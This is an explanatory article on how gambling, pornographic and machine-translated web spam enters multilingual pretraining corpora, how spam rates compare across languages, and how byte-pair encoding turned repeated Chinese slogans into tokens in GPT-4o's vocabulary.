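# How spam web pages in pretraining data shape what language models associate

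## What are spam-laden aggregator pages, and how does their text reach a language model?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is web spam, which people publish to attract search engines or advertise a service, and which has little or no meaning for a reader. Developers use a training collection, called a corpus, first to set the model's vocabulary, the list of text units it reads and writes, and then to train the model. Spam can leave traces at either step. The traces are clearest in Chinese, where phrases from gambling and pornographic sites have become units in the vocabularies of widely used models. There is less evidence that spam changes how a model behaves, and the least evidence on whether it contributes to a cross-lingual safety gap, a difference between languages in how often a model gives harmful or unreliable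 answers to equivalent requests.

One such page is in mC4, a multilingual corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl, the public archive of crawled web pages. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Chinese news page. The middle is normal text, but gambling phrases fill the beginning and end. One of them, 大发快三 (the name of a lottery game), occurs 67 times. The record has a timestamp of 18 October 2019, and the page's address no longer works. Zhang and colleagues chose the page as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such pages are. The saved text also doesn't show who added the phrases. The site's owner may have copied a news article to carry the advertising, or an intruder may have added the advertising to a legitimate page. These two kinds of page look alike in a corpus, although different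 businesses produce them.

### The kinds of page and the money behind them

The simplest spam page repeats the words that people search for. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), explain why this works. A classic way to score a page for a search word multiplies the word's share of the page by its rarity in the whole collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its share is 0.2. If 4 of 40 pages contain the word, its rarity is 40/4 = 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. Adding ten more copies of "apple" raises the share to 16 of 40, or 0.4, and doubles the score to 4 without giving the reader any new information. A spammer who wants traffic from many searches pastes in whole dictionaries instead, so that the page gets a small score for almost any search.

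Google lists keyword stuffing among the practices that can push a site down its search results or out of them, and its policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search. Plain repetition is easy to detect, so spammers hide it in other people's writing. An aggregator page is one that a program assembles from text copied from other sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers who copy news articles and insert advertising terms at random positions, and others who join sentences from several sources. Copying takes almost no effort, and a real article on a rare subject competes with few other pages. The result can be hard to tell from honest text. Kilgarriff and Suchomel, in *Web spam*, found many English pages about "Moroccan oil" that shuffled the same short, respectable sentences into different orders. They concluded that marketing is not easy to distinguish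 from spam.

A mirror page is a full or near-full copy of a page at another address. Many copies are legitimate, such as syndicated news stories. Spammers copy pages because search engines also treat a page as more important when other pages link to it. Cloning a web directory gives a spammer many links to well-known sites at once. Other spammers copy something useful, such as technical documentation, wait for people to link to the copy, and use hidden links to pass that importance on to the pages they want to promote.

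Spammers can hijack an established web address to exploit its reputation, which is quicker than spending years building their own. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), a three-year study of web addresses hosted on cloud services, documents one method. An organisation gives up a cloud resource but forgets to delete the record that directs one of its web addresses there. An attacker then registers the abandoned resource under the same name and controls what appears at the organisation's address. The study found 17,698 hijacked addresses, to which attackers had uploaded an average of 31,810 HTML files per site. Much of the content was gambling. Referral codes in the links show that the gambling site pays the hijacker a small amount for each page view, more for each new account and more again when the visitor spends money. The codes also suggest that the hijackers and the gambling sites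 are separate businesses.

Other attackers break into working sites. In *Just Dork and Crawl*, Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025) searched Indonesian sites for gambling keywords for a month and confirmed 346 defaced pages on 147 sites. Two thirds of the pages belonged to academic or government domains, and one page contained the word "slot" 715 times. Indonesian law forbids gambling, which may be why its promoters use other people's websites instead of ordinary advertising.

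Machine translation lets a publisher copy text into other languages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped sentences from Common Crawl that translate one another, across 90 languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored, which suggests that machines produced them. The researchers then traced 100 widely translated English sentences to their sources. Most came from low-quality articles on topics like tips for new boat owners. The researchers infer that publishers produce cheap English text for advertising revenue, then translate it in bulk to earn more from other languages. In a low-resource language, which has little text available for training, such copies can make up a large share of the text online. This material poses a different problem from the gambling page, since it is clumsy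 prose that usually lacks a block of slogans.

### From the page to the model

A penalty from Google lowers a page in search results but leaves it on the web, where other crawlers can fetch it. Kilgarriff and Suchomel point out that researchers who build a corpus from search results benefit from the search engine's defences against spam, while those who crawl the web directly need their own.

Common Crawl adds 3–5 billion pages a month to an archive of over 300 billion. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) explains that Common Crawl's software scores each domain by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect that domain to all the others, and fetches more pages from domains with high scores. When Common Crawl released such a ranking in 2017, it wrote that spam had less influence on it. Staff also intervene by hand when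 the crawler gets stuck among interlinked junk pages. To limit duplicates and spam, the crawler earlier did not follow links directly, as an engineer explained in David and Nagel's exchange *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (2016).

These measures work best against junk that nobody else links to. They should do less against hijacked sites, because each page inherits its domain's score, so a casino page on a university's site gets the university's rank. Timing also matters, because a crawler copies a page as it is on the day of the visit. Zagi and colleagues found that half of first repairs took longer than about 33 hours, and that 150 of the 346 pages were defaced again after a clean period. Common Crawl also leaves much spam in on purpose. In an early post, it argued that people who want to build a spam filter need a crawl with spam in it, and that automatic detection sometimes flags legitimate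 pages. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, so how spam reached their models is partly guesswork.

The next step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies plain text with the markup removed, and C4, the English corpus on which Google researchers modelled mC4, started from that version, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Removing markup should delete the keyword lists that spammers put in a page's invisible header, but it does not delete hidden text. Zagi and colleagues found gambling text on 51.7% of pages under an instruction that tells the browser not to display it, and on 22.8% at positions far off the screen. An extractor that simply deletes tags removes the instruction and keeps the words, so the corpus can contain advertising that no visitor saw.

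A language identifier then sorts the pages. For mC4, introduced in *mT5* (2020), Xue, Constant and colleagues kept a page if the program was at least 70% confident of its main language. C4 had required 99% confidence that a page was in English. This step can remove strings of symbols and jumbles of several languages, but Chinese gambling phrases on a Chinese page only help the program identify the page as Chinese. Errors can also file spam under the wrong language. *IT5* (2022) cites an audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2021), that found 16% of a random sample of mC4 texts under the wrong language label. The audit also covers OSCAR, a multilingual corpus whose makers identified languages line by line, removed duplicates and applied no other filter.

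The filters of mC4 were stricter, but the news page could still pass them. Xue and colleagues required at least three lines of 200 or more characters, which an ordinary article can supply. They also discarded pages that contained words from a public list of obscenities, but that list aims mainly at pornography and is unlikely to include the name of a lottery game. C4 had also dropped every line that did not end in an English punctuation mark. That rule might have helped, since strings of keywords often lack one, but Xue and colleagues gave it up because many languages do not use those marks. The remaining filters mostly accepted or rejected whole pages, so spam at the top and bottom of a page could get through along with a sound article in the middle. Some developers add a classifier that compares each page with a trusted source such as Wikipedia, but a page that is mostly news may pass that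 too.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated pages, is the natural defence against mirrors, and for mC4 it also covered lines that recur across pages. A block of gambling phrases that appears unchanged on a thousand sites should shrink to roughly one copy, but that copy can still repeat a name dozens of times. Spammers also vary their text. Kilgarriff and Suchomel noticed spam that escaped their deduplication program because its makers had randomly replaced words with synonyms. Inserting terms at random positions in an article also makes each copy slightly different. Deduplication misses translated copies entirely, because a program that compares strings finds no match between an English page and its Swahili translation.

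Developers now build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a phrase. The GPT tokenizer keeps "Words" whole but splits "indivisible" into "indiv" and "isible". The vocabulary is the fixed, numbered list of all tokens. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, 您好 ("hello") is number 188,633. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of units. A phrase that spam repeats often enough can therefore become a single token, called a spam token. 大发快三 is one in the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with later OpenAI models up to GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues call the Chinese ones "polluted Chinese tokens", a slightly wider term that also covers phrases they judged merely odd or useless.

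A tokenizer and its model may be trained on different text. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, has a tokenizer trained on a subset of the model's corpus, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its tokenizer on a 24-gigabyte sample. If a developer cleans the main corpus after fixing the vocabulary, a spam token can remain in the vocabulary even though it rarely appears in the model's training data. A model may also be trained on a lot of spam that its tokenizer splits into ordinary pieces. A spam token is therefore direct evidence about the tokenizer's training text but only indirect evidence about the model's.

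In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A toy embedding might be (3, 4), whose norm, or length as a vector, is 5. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. Training also forms associations, which are learned tendencies to produce or predict one piece of text when another is present. For instance, the model learns to predict "York" after "New". In the same way, it learns from a page that lists gambling names in a row to predict one name after another. For a rare word, most of the examples the model learns from may be spam. In an English web corpus from 2012, Kilgarriff and Suchomel found that twelve of the fourteen uses of "lethiferous" were spam.

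Pretraining has no step that removes spam, but developers decide how often to sample each language. To train both the tokenizer and the model, Xue and colleagues sampled languages in proportion to their number of pages raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousandth as many pages as another supplies about an eighth as many examples, so each of its pages comes up roughly 126 times as often as a page in the larger language. This helps small languages, but it also makes any spam among their pages come up more often.

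Post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, could teach a model not to produce advertisements if developers include suitable examples. But it does not normally remove tokens from the vocabulary, and people who write example answers have little reason to mention illegal lotteries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pretraining ties the spam phrases to one another and that the phrases do not come up again in post-training, so a model given one phrase tends to answer with others. They checked this idea briefly with the news page, which shows that the phrases occur together in a public corpus, but not that any GPT model learned from such pages.

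A glitch token is a token that makes a model behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat it. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 to repeat 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master"), a single token in their vocabulary, and all three failed. Glitch tokens are often under-trained, meaning that they are in the vocabulary but seldom or never appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues propose a somewhat different cause, which is that the phrases appeared often in pretraining but not in later training. Failure to repeat the phrase is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires evidence about the model's own training data.

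## How much spam is in web corpora, and is it worse outside English?

Published figures for the share of spam in web text range from under 1% to about 80%. Much of the variation arises because researchers have counted different units (sites, pages, sentences or tokens), studied both raw crawls and cleaned corpora, and seldom defined spam the same way. Some widely used corpora contain a great deal of Chinese spam. It is less certain that other languages in general have more spam than English, because few researchers have applied the same standard to several languages.

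### Early counts

*Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) is the oldest comparison of spam rates across languages and still one of the fairest. Ntoulas and colleagues took random pages in each of the five most common languages from 105 million that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004, and labelled them by hand. They judged 13.8% of the English pages to be spam (2,364 of 17,168), compared with about 22% of the German pages and 25% of the French ones. A survey of web spam detection in *SIGKDD Explorations* gives their Japanese figure as 9%. For Chinese, the fifth language, the 2006 paper has a bar in a chart but no number.

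English therefore fell in the middle. Spam varied more by top-level domain than by language. About 70% of pages under .biz were spam, while the sample from .edu contained none. Microsoft's crawler already avoided some spam, so the true shares were probably higher. These counts are 22 years old, so they are weak evidence about the web that current models learned from.

The choice of sample can greatly change the measured share of spam. Kilgarriff and Suchomel cite two collections of British websites that researchers had labelled for spam. The 2006 collection had 26% spam and the 2007 collection had 6%, though spam had not collapsed within a year. Only the 2007 collection was a uniform random sample, so only its figure estimates how common spam sites were.

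Their own evidence is about growth in spam. They crawled the English web in 2008 and again in 2012 by the same methods, adjusted each word's count for the size of the corpus, and ranked words by how much more frequent they had become. "Jewelries" occurred 35 times in the first corpus and 18,012 times in the second, an increase of more than a hundredfold even after the adjustment. Of the 100 dictionary words whose frequency grew most, 96 were strongly associated with spam. The exceptions were three forms of "twitter" and the word "voltaic". This is good evidence that English spam increased, but it doesn't show what share of either corpus was spam, because the method covers only the words that changed most.

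In *Removing Spam from Web Corpora Through Supervised Learning*, Suchomel (2020) describes a collection of 1,630 English web pages used to train a spam classifier. Spam pages make up 9% of the collection (146 pages), but this is not a spam rate for the web, because he added 107 of them deliberately to cover common spam topics such as medication and essay-writing services. Only 39 turned up among random documents. The classifier later removed 35% of the documents from an English corpus of 58 million pages. That figure is not a spam rate either, because Suchomel set the classifier to risk discarding good pages rather than let spam through.

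### Wrong-language text and poor translation

In many small languages, web corpora have bigger defects than spam. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers label a random sample of up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five multilingual datasets. The volunteers found no correct sentences in the samples from 15 corpora, and they found that less than half of the text was usable in 87.

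These figures do not measure spam. The volunteers marked text that was in the wrong language, not language at all, or wrongly translated, and they flagged pornography separately. Their instructions were to count boilerplate and short phrases repeated many times as correct, so a line that repeated the name of a Chinese lottery could pass as correct Chinese.

The averages also need care because Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest languages, and some volunteers used dictionaries and web searches to judge languages they could not read. The figure of 16% for mC4 text under the wrong language label counts every language equally, and it fell to 2.3% when they weighted the languages by size. A developer who trains on the whole of mC4 will therefore meet few such errors, but someone who wants only its Shona text will find that much of it is Kinyarwanda.

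Pornography made up 0.48% of sentences in OSCAR when every language counted equally and 1.63% when larger languages counted for more, so it was not confined to small languages. It was much more common in CCAligned, a dataset that pairs web pages with their English versions. Volunteers flagged more than 10% of the CCAligned sample as pornographic in 11 languages. The rate was 24% for Oromo, 14% for Latvian, 6% for Vietnamese, 4% for Turkish and 1% for Chinese. These rates are rough because most languages had samples of about 100 sentences, but they don't suggest that pornography was unusually common in Chinese.

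Machine translation is harder to count, because a reader has to know the language well to notice it. Suchomel worked with the Estonian linguist Kristina Koppel, who checked the 1,000 largest sites in a 2019 crawl of the Estonian web. Those sites supplied 77% of the crawl's pages. Of the pages from those sites, 16% came from sites she marked as computer-generated, most of them machine-translated, and another 6% from sites that were poor for other reasons. She gave each site a single label, so the figures count some good pages as bad and miss some bad pages on sites she marked as good.

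A check of Lao text found a much higher rate, but in a sample likely to contain bad translations. *Current Challenges in Web Corpus Building* (Jakubíček, Kovář and colleagues, 2020) reports that a native speaker looked at text from 991 web domains with "/lo/" in their addresses and judged 761 of them, or 77%, to be bad Lao. Sites with such addresses usually offer versions in many languages, and the researchers' rule of thumb is that a site with an Esperanto version is always machine-translated. Removing the bad domains, along with others the researchers found by inspecting the largest sites, cut the corpus by only about 9% of its tokens.

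Jakubíček and colleagues explain the pattern by the size of the market. The owner of a cheap shopping site or a blog platform will not pay a human to translate it for a few million readers, so it is either machine-translated or not translated at all. This fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that sentences with versions in many languages tend to be poor translations. Most of this material also differs from spam on hijacked sites because the site's owner publishes it openly and leaves it up. Hacked pages soon disappear. Jakubíček and colleagues could almost never open one a few weeks after crawling it, so anyone checking such a page usually has only the saved copy.

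For the smallest languages, the typical page may come from Wikipedia or a Bible site, rather than being spam or a bad translation. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents come from Wikipedia or Bible sites, mostly Bible sites. Spam must therefore be a minority of the documents in those languages, though a model trained on them will learn a narrow kind of prose.

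### Chinese spam, counted in tokens

The figures for Chinese use a different method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. They trained a tokenizer on a random part of mC4, picked out its polluted tokens and checked them by hand in the corpus. They then divided the bytes those tokens occupy by the bytes all Chinese tokens occupy. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so a four-character lottery name that occurs ten times adds 120 bytes to the polluted total. A separate estimate from the vocabulary alone was 3.13%.

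This figure counts spam phrases rather than pages. If a news page has gambling phrases at the top and bottom, the count includes those phrases but not the article between them. It misses spam phrases too rare to become tokens, and the ordinary words that spammers put around spam phrases. It also includes phrases such as "watch online" that appear on legitimate pages too.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, puts the polluted share of mC4 much higher, at 25.41%. The figure is probably higher mainly because it covers only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, while most words in ordinary Chinese have one or two. If a text has 90 short words and 10 long phrases, and 2 of the long phrases are spam, then spam is 2% of all the tokens but 20% of the long ones. The 2026 count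 also weights every occurrence of a token equally, whatever its length, and relies on a language model for the labels.

To audit the Chinese text of 11 open corpora, the team took between 0.19% and 14% of each, trained a tokenizer on the sample, and had a fine-tuned model classify every long token with the help of web search results. The model labeled each token as normal or as one of five kinds of pollution: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video, and "anomalous" phrases that are odd or out of place. On a test set, it agreed with human experts 97.32% of the time. The results for six of the corpora show the range of pollution.

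| Corpus | Source of the text | Polluted share of long Chinese tokens | Largest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Common Crawl, meant as raw material | 83.38% | Adult, 76.10% |
| mC4 | Common Crawl, filtered by simple rules | 25.41% | Gambling, 23.17% |
| HPLT 3.0 | Common Crawl and Internet Archive, scored and filtered | 4.95% | Adult, 1.95% |
| CulturaX | mC4 and OSCAR combined, then cleaned | 3.36% | Gambling, 2.45% |
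| SkyPile | Chinese web pages, filtered | 0.61% | Anomalous, 0.42% |
| WuDao | Chinese web pages and other sources, cleaned by rules | 0.50% | Anomalous, 0.31% |

The level of pollution a model inherits from Chinese web text therefore depends on the corpus. CulturaX draws on the two most polluted corpora in the audit but contains only a small fraction of their spam. The kind of spam also varies, with mostly adult phrases in OSCAR and mostly gambling in mC4. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 106,671 different polluted tokens across all 11 corpora, and 96% of them appeared in only one corpus.

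They also audited the Chinese part of Common Crawl, using the February crawl of each year. The polluted share of long tokens was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. Adult phrases alone made up 69% in 2026. Gambling phrases fell from 5.3% to 0.2% over the five years, which they link to a police campaign against gambling sites that target Chinese users from abroad.

This does not mean that four in five Chinese pages are spam. The count gives a spam page more weight than an ordinary page of the same length, because keyword lists consist largely of long phrases and ordinary prose mostly of short words. The categories are also broad enough to include the name of the popular game Honor of Kings, whether it appears in an advertisement or a review. Each year's figure comes from about 10 gigabytes of a single crawl, so a sudden jump may partly reflect which sites the crawler visited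 that month.

The method also cannot provide an English figure to compare with the Chinese one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained vocabularies of 150,000 tokens on Chinese and English text from Common Crawl, and found 76,404 polluted tokens in the Chinese vocabulary and 413 in the English one. Chinese has no spaces between words, so its phrase for "online casino" can become one token. English spam phrases usually consist of several words, which the tokenizer does not merge. The researchers warn against taking the smaller count as evidence that English has less spam.

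### Other languages by a common standard

Manual inspection of one corpus in many languages gives a better comparison. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus in almost 200 languages. Native or fluent speakers inspected random documents in 23 of them, averaging 348 documents per language. They flagged pornography, text in the wrong language, leftovers of page layout such as menus, and "unnatural" text. The "unnatural" label is the closest the inspection comes to a spam rate, but it covers heavy boilerplate and very obvious machine translation as well as word lists written for search engines.

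The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the limited number of documents.

| Language | Pornographic | Unnatural | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Chinese | 0–3% | 2–8% | 0–2% |
| Hindi | 0–1% | 1–6% | 0–4% |
| Russian | 0–1% | 2–5% | 0–1% |
| Yoruba | 0–3% | 0–5% | 4–11% |
| French | 0–4% | 10–21% | 0–1% |
| Japanese | 0–2% | 13–23% | 0–1% |
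| Czech | 0–1% | 24–30% | 0–1% |
| Bosnian | 0% | 3–8% | 66–75% |

English is among the cleaner languages here, but Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Yoruba are close to it, and the intervals overlap. French and Japanese look worse than Yoruba, even though they have far more text. Most of the Bosnian corpus is Serbian, which is a different kind of problem.

The differences in "unnatural" text may reflect the readers as much as the languages. One Czech reader labelled 34% of documents unnatural and another labelled 1%, a wider gap than between most of the languages in the table. Judgements of pornography and of the wrong language depend less on taste, and the rates of pornography hardly differ between languages.

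The inspection also covers a corpus that its makers had already filtered, so it cannot show how much spam each language originally had. Some spam remained after filtering. Oepen and colleagues listed the most common word sequences in each language and found adult phrases, notably in European languages, and betting phrases in some datasets. Both were more prominent than in the previous version of the corpus. The token audit's figure of 4.95% for Chinese in the same corpus is compatible with the readers' results, though the two measure different things.

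Reports on GPT-4o's vocabulary also suggest that spam is not worse in every language other than English. Zeyi Yang wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024 that the long Hindi and Bengali tokens did not have the problems of the Chinese ones. The HPLT readers' low rates for Hindi are consistent with this. But a vocabulary can be clean even if the corpus behind it was not, because rarer spam phrases do not get their own tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that Korean tokens reportedly have a problem similar to the Chinese one.

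These audits provide no comparable rate for several languages in which gambling spam is a known problem. The HPLT inspection did not include Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Korean, Turkish or Arabic. The CCAligned samples give rates of pornography for Vietnamese and Turkish, but not of gambling. Zagi and colleagues found defaced Indonesian pages by searching for gambling words, which does not measure how common such pages are.

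There is therefore good evidence that data outside English has more text in the wrong language and more poor translation, mainly in languages with little text online. There is also strong evidence that lightly filtered Chinese corpora contain a lot of spam, but there is no current count of the same kind for English. In the last hand-labelled comparison of raw crawls, English had less spam than German and French but more than Japanese.

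### Closed platforms and the Chinese web

One reason to expect a high share of spam in Chinese crawls is that crawlers can't reach much of the honest writing in Chinese. Crawlers can save only what a site shows to any visitor, and a great deal of everyday conversation in China takes place in apps such as WeChat, where only members can read chats and groups. People who might once have written on a public forum or a personal website now write in these apps. Spammers who want visitors from search engines have to stay on the open web.

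When legitimate pages move into apps that crawlers can't reach, the share of spam among the remaining pages rises even if the amount of spam stays the same. If a crawler can reach 100 pages and 5 are spam, the share is 5%. If 60 of the legitimate pages move into an app, the same 5 spam pages are among 40, and the share rises to 12.5%.

The best-documented case of such a shift is Laos. Jakubíček and colleagues observe that where the internet spread late, many companies and institutions have a Facebook page and no website. Laos has over 7 million people, a quarter of them online at the time. Half a year of crawling produced about 100 million words of Lao after cleaning. Slovenia has 2 million people, almost 80% of them online, and the same team could collect a billion words of Slovene without special effort.

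*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell et al., 2025) describes another corpus with an even wider gap, about 29,500 Lao documents and 10.3 million Slovene ones. Closed platforms are unlikely to be the only cause, since fewer people in Laos were online and programs may be worse at recognising Lao. Jakubíček and colleagues see no remedy, because collecting text from social networks is usually illegal and technically difficult.

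The same explanation is plausible for China, but it is an inference, because none of these studies measures how much text has moved to closed apps. Chinese has more than a billion speakers, but Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that it makes up 5.19% of the records in Common Crawl, compared with 45.14% for English. Closed apps could help explain this small share, but so could Chinese sites that block foreign crawlers, or a crawler that favours domains with many links from the rest of the world.

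Closed platforms also cannot fully explain the Common Crawl figures. People move to apps over many years, but the polluted share of long tokens nearly halved between 2023 and 2024 and then more than doubled by 2026. Changes in the spam, or in the sites that the crawler visited, more likely caused such fast swings. The open Chinese web also still holds plenty of ordinary writing. SkyPile contains 620 gigabytes of text from about 233 million public web pages, with a polluted share of 0.61%.

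## How do spam phrases become tokens in a model's vocabulary?

Byte-pair encoding chooses tokens by how often sequences of characters appear, regardless of their meaning, so a gambling slogan can become a token in the same way as an ordinary word. A long slogan is more likely to become a token than other long phrases because spammers paste it thousands of times, while people seldom write the same ten characters in the same order by chance.

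### Byte-pair encoding on a small corpus

Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithm in three stages. A program first splits the text into chunks, for instance at spaces. It then breaks each chunk into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and these form the starting vocabulary. Finally, it counts every pair of neighbouring units and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this last stage, treating each new token as a unit, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. A merge can only join units inside the same chunk.

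Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, and each carries the lottery name 大发快三 once, on a line of its own. The rest is ordinary text. The word 大家 ("everyone") occurs there 2,500 times and 快乐 ("happy") 1,500 times, but the sentences vary so much that neither word has the same neighbour more than 25 times. No other pair of characters occurs more than 25 times either. A real program would start from bytes, three for each Chinese character. To keep the example short, suppose it has already assembled the bytes into characters. The next five merges are then:

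| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 大 + 家 | 2,500 | 大家 |
| 2 | 快 + 乐 | 1,500 | 快乐 |
| 3 | 大 + 发 | 1,000 | 大发 |
| 4 | 大发 + 快 | 1,000 | 大发快 |
| 5 | 大发快 + 三 | 1,000 | 大发快三 |

At the third merge, the pairs 大发, 发快 and 快三 all have a count of 1,000, and the program takes the first. The next two merges also have a count of 1,000, because 大发 is always followed by 快, and 大发快 is always followed by 三. The ordinary words stop growing at two characters because the most common pair that contains either of them now has a count of 25. So the lottery name is now one token, while 大家快乐 ("everyone is happy") stays two, although both of its words are more common than the lottery name.

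The program counts every occurrence of the name, including repeats on the same page. One news page in mC4 repeats this name 67 times, and fifteen pages like it would have the same effect as the 1,000 pages in the example.

Partly merged phrases such as 大发快 also stay in the vocabulary. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, for example, the five-character Chinese name of a Japanese porn actor is token 185,946. Three pieces of the name are also tokens: the second and third characters, the second to fourth, and the second to fifth. Zhang and colleagues judged that these pieces relate only to her name. The tokenizer apparently merged the second and third characters first, then added the fourth, the fifth, and finally the first.

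Any text that websites repeat word for word can become a token in this way. The roughly 1,500 long Chinese tokens of Baichuan, a Chinese model, include "Copyright belongs to the original author" and several phrases about Covid (suchenzang, 2023). GLM-4, another Chinese model, has tokens for the recipe instruction "pour vegetable oil into the pan and heat it" and for "picture sent from the Jianshu app", a caption from a blogging service. A long token is evidence that text was repeated, but a person still has to judge whether that text was spam.

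### What spaces have to do with it

OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's vocabulary, called o200k_base, together with the pattern that splits text into chunks before any merging. A chunk of letters is an unbroken run, sometimes with a single space or symbol in front, and Chinese characters count as letters. Separate rules cover digits, punctuation and blank space.

Spaces split the English phrase "win the lottery every day" into five chunks, and no merge can join them. The Chinese equivalent, 天天中彩票, has no spaces and is one chunk. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a longer Chinese version, which begins with "WeChat official account", as token 181,081 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. That slogan has eight words in English and would take at least eight tokens, however many pages repeated it.

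Thai and Japanese also lack spaces between words, so whole slogans can become tokens in those languages too. GPT-4o's pattern made this easier for Thai. Thai script uses marks above and below the letters for some vowels and tones, and computers store these marks as separate characters. GPT-4's pattern did not allow such marks inside a run of letters, so it split Thai phrases wherever one occurred. It split สล็อต, the Thai word for a slot machine, into two chunks, while GPT-4o's pattern keeps the word whole.

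Hindi script has similar vowel signs, and the newer pattern also keeps Hindi words whole. But Hindi has spaces between words, so a chunk never holds more than one. Vietnamese has spaces between syllables, so its word for "lottery", xổ số, makes two chunks. Zagi and colleagues found an Indonesian spam page that repeats "slot" 715 times, but such repetition can leave nothing in the vocabulary except that short word, which English text would put there anyway.

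A spam phrase in a language that puts spaces between words can still become a token if the spammer leaves out the spaces, as in a web address. The best-known junk token in an older OpenAI vocabulary is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username made of three words run together.

Other developers split text in much the same way. *tiktoken 3.5.0*, an unofficial library that reproduces several companies' tokenizers, uses the same pattern for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Its pattern for the Qwen2 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, differs only in how it handles digits.

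A vocabulary without spam tokens therefore doesn't prove that the data is clean. In languages that put spaces between words, slogans couldn't have become tokens, so their absence is almost no evidence that the data didn't contain them. Their absence is stronger evidence in Chinese, but rarer spam phrases can still be in the data without becoming tokens.

### The discovery in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's. The larger vocabulary reduces the computation needed to process languages other than English, because a phrase stored as one token takes less computation than the same phrase split into several. Yang and colleagues give an example of a Chinese text that takes 12 tokens in GPT-4 and two in GPT-4o.

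The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, published a list of the 100 longest Chinese tokens. Anyone could have made the list, since the script behind it just turns each numbered token back into text, measures its length and uses a language detector to pick out the Chinese. The GitHub user leavyli kept a copy of the script. The results appeared three days later in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). Only three of the 100 tokens were phrases that people might use in everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

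The magazine also found a plausible explanation for at least five GPT-4o tokens that contain the name of a Chinese porn site. Google had indexed a page of search results on the US National Institutes of Health website, and the page listed the porn site. Search pages often print whatever a visitor typed, so a spammer can place a name on a trusted site without breaking into it.

As one commenter on Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) pointed out, a list of the longest tokens will contain far more spam than the documents do, because spammers often repeat long phrases. The small corpus above shows the same effect. Every token longer than two characters came from the slogan, though the slogan made up less than a third of the text. Some readers still took the list as a measure of the training data. The Language Log post stated that phrases like those on the list made up 90% of the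 language used to train the model, and commenters objected.

The longest tokens in other languages depend just as much on what people repeat. Language Log quotes a report that many of the long Japanese tokens are ways to say "thank you", while the Russian ones concern government and public institutions. One user of X reported spam among the Korean tokens, but a commenter on Language Log found that the longest ones were mostly common verbs with formal endings and English words in Korean spelling.

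MIT Technology Review's report that Hindi and Bengali tokens were clean came from Deedy Das, an investor who speaks both languages. He suggested that websites in these languages are mostly news and attract few spammers. He may be right, but the clean tokens are weak evidence, because both languages put spaces between words, which keeps slogans out of the vocabulary however much spam there is. The same is true of English, so Cai's remark that the English tokens seemed fine is also weak evidence.

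OpenAI has kept the vocabulary through several generations of models. *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a later version of the unofficial library, lists o200k_base for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6. The programmer Simon Willison reports a test by William Liu in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, all gave the same token count for each of 31 texts. Two different vocabularies would almost certainly have given different counts for at least one text, so GPT-6 probably uses the same one. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Willison wrote.

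### A census of the spam tokens

Cai's list covered only 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues set out to label every Chinese token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, with a team of twelve native speakers, six of them experts with doctorates. For an unclear phrase, the team searched Google with the safety filter off. If at least three of the first five results were pornographic or about gambling, the team labeled the phrase accordingly. This rule identifies phrases that look innocent, such as 青青草 ("green grass"), the name of a pornographic app. It also distinguishes the porn actor's name from Donald Trump's (token 161,031), which returns ordinary news.

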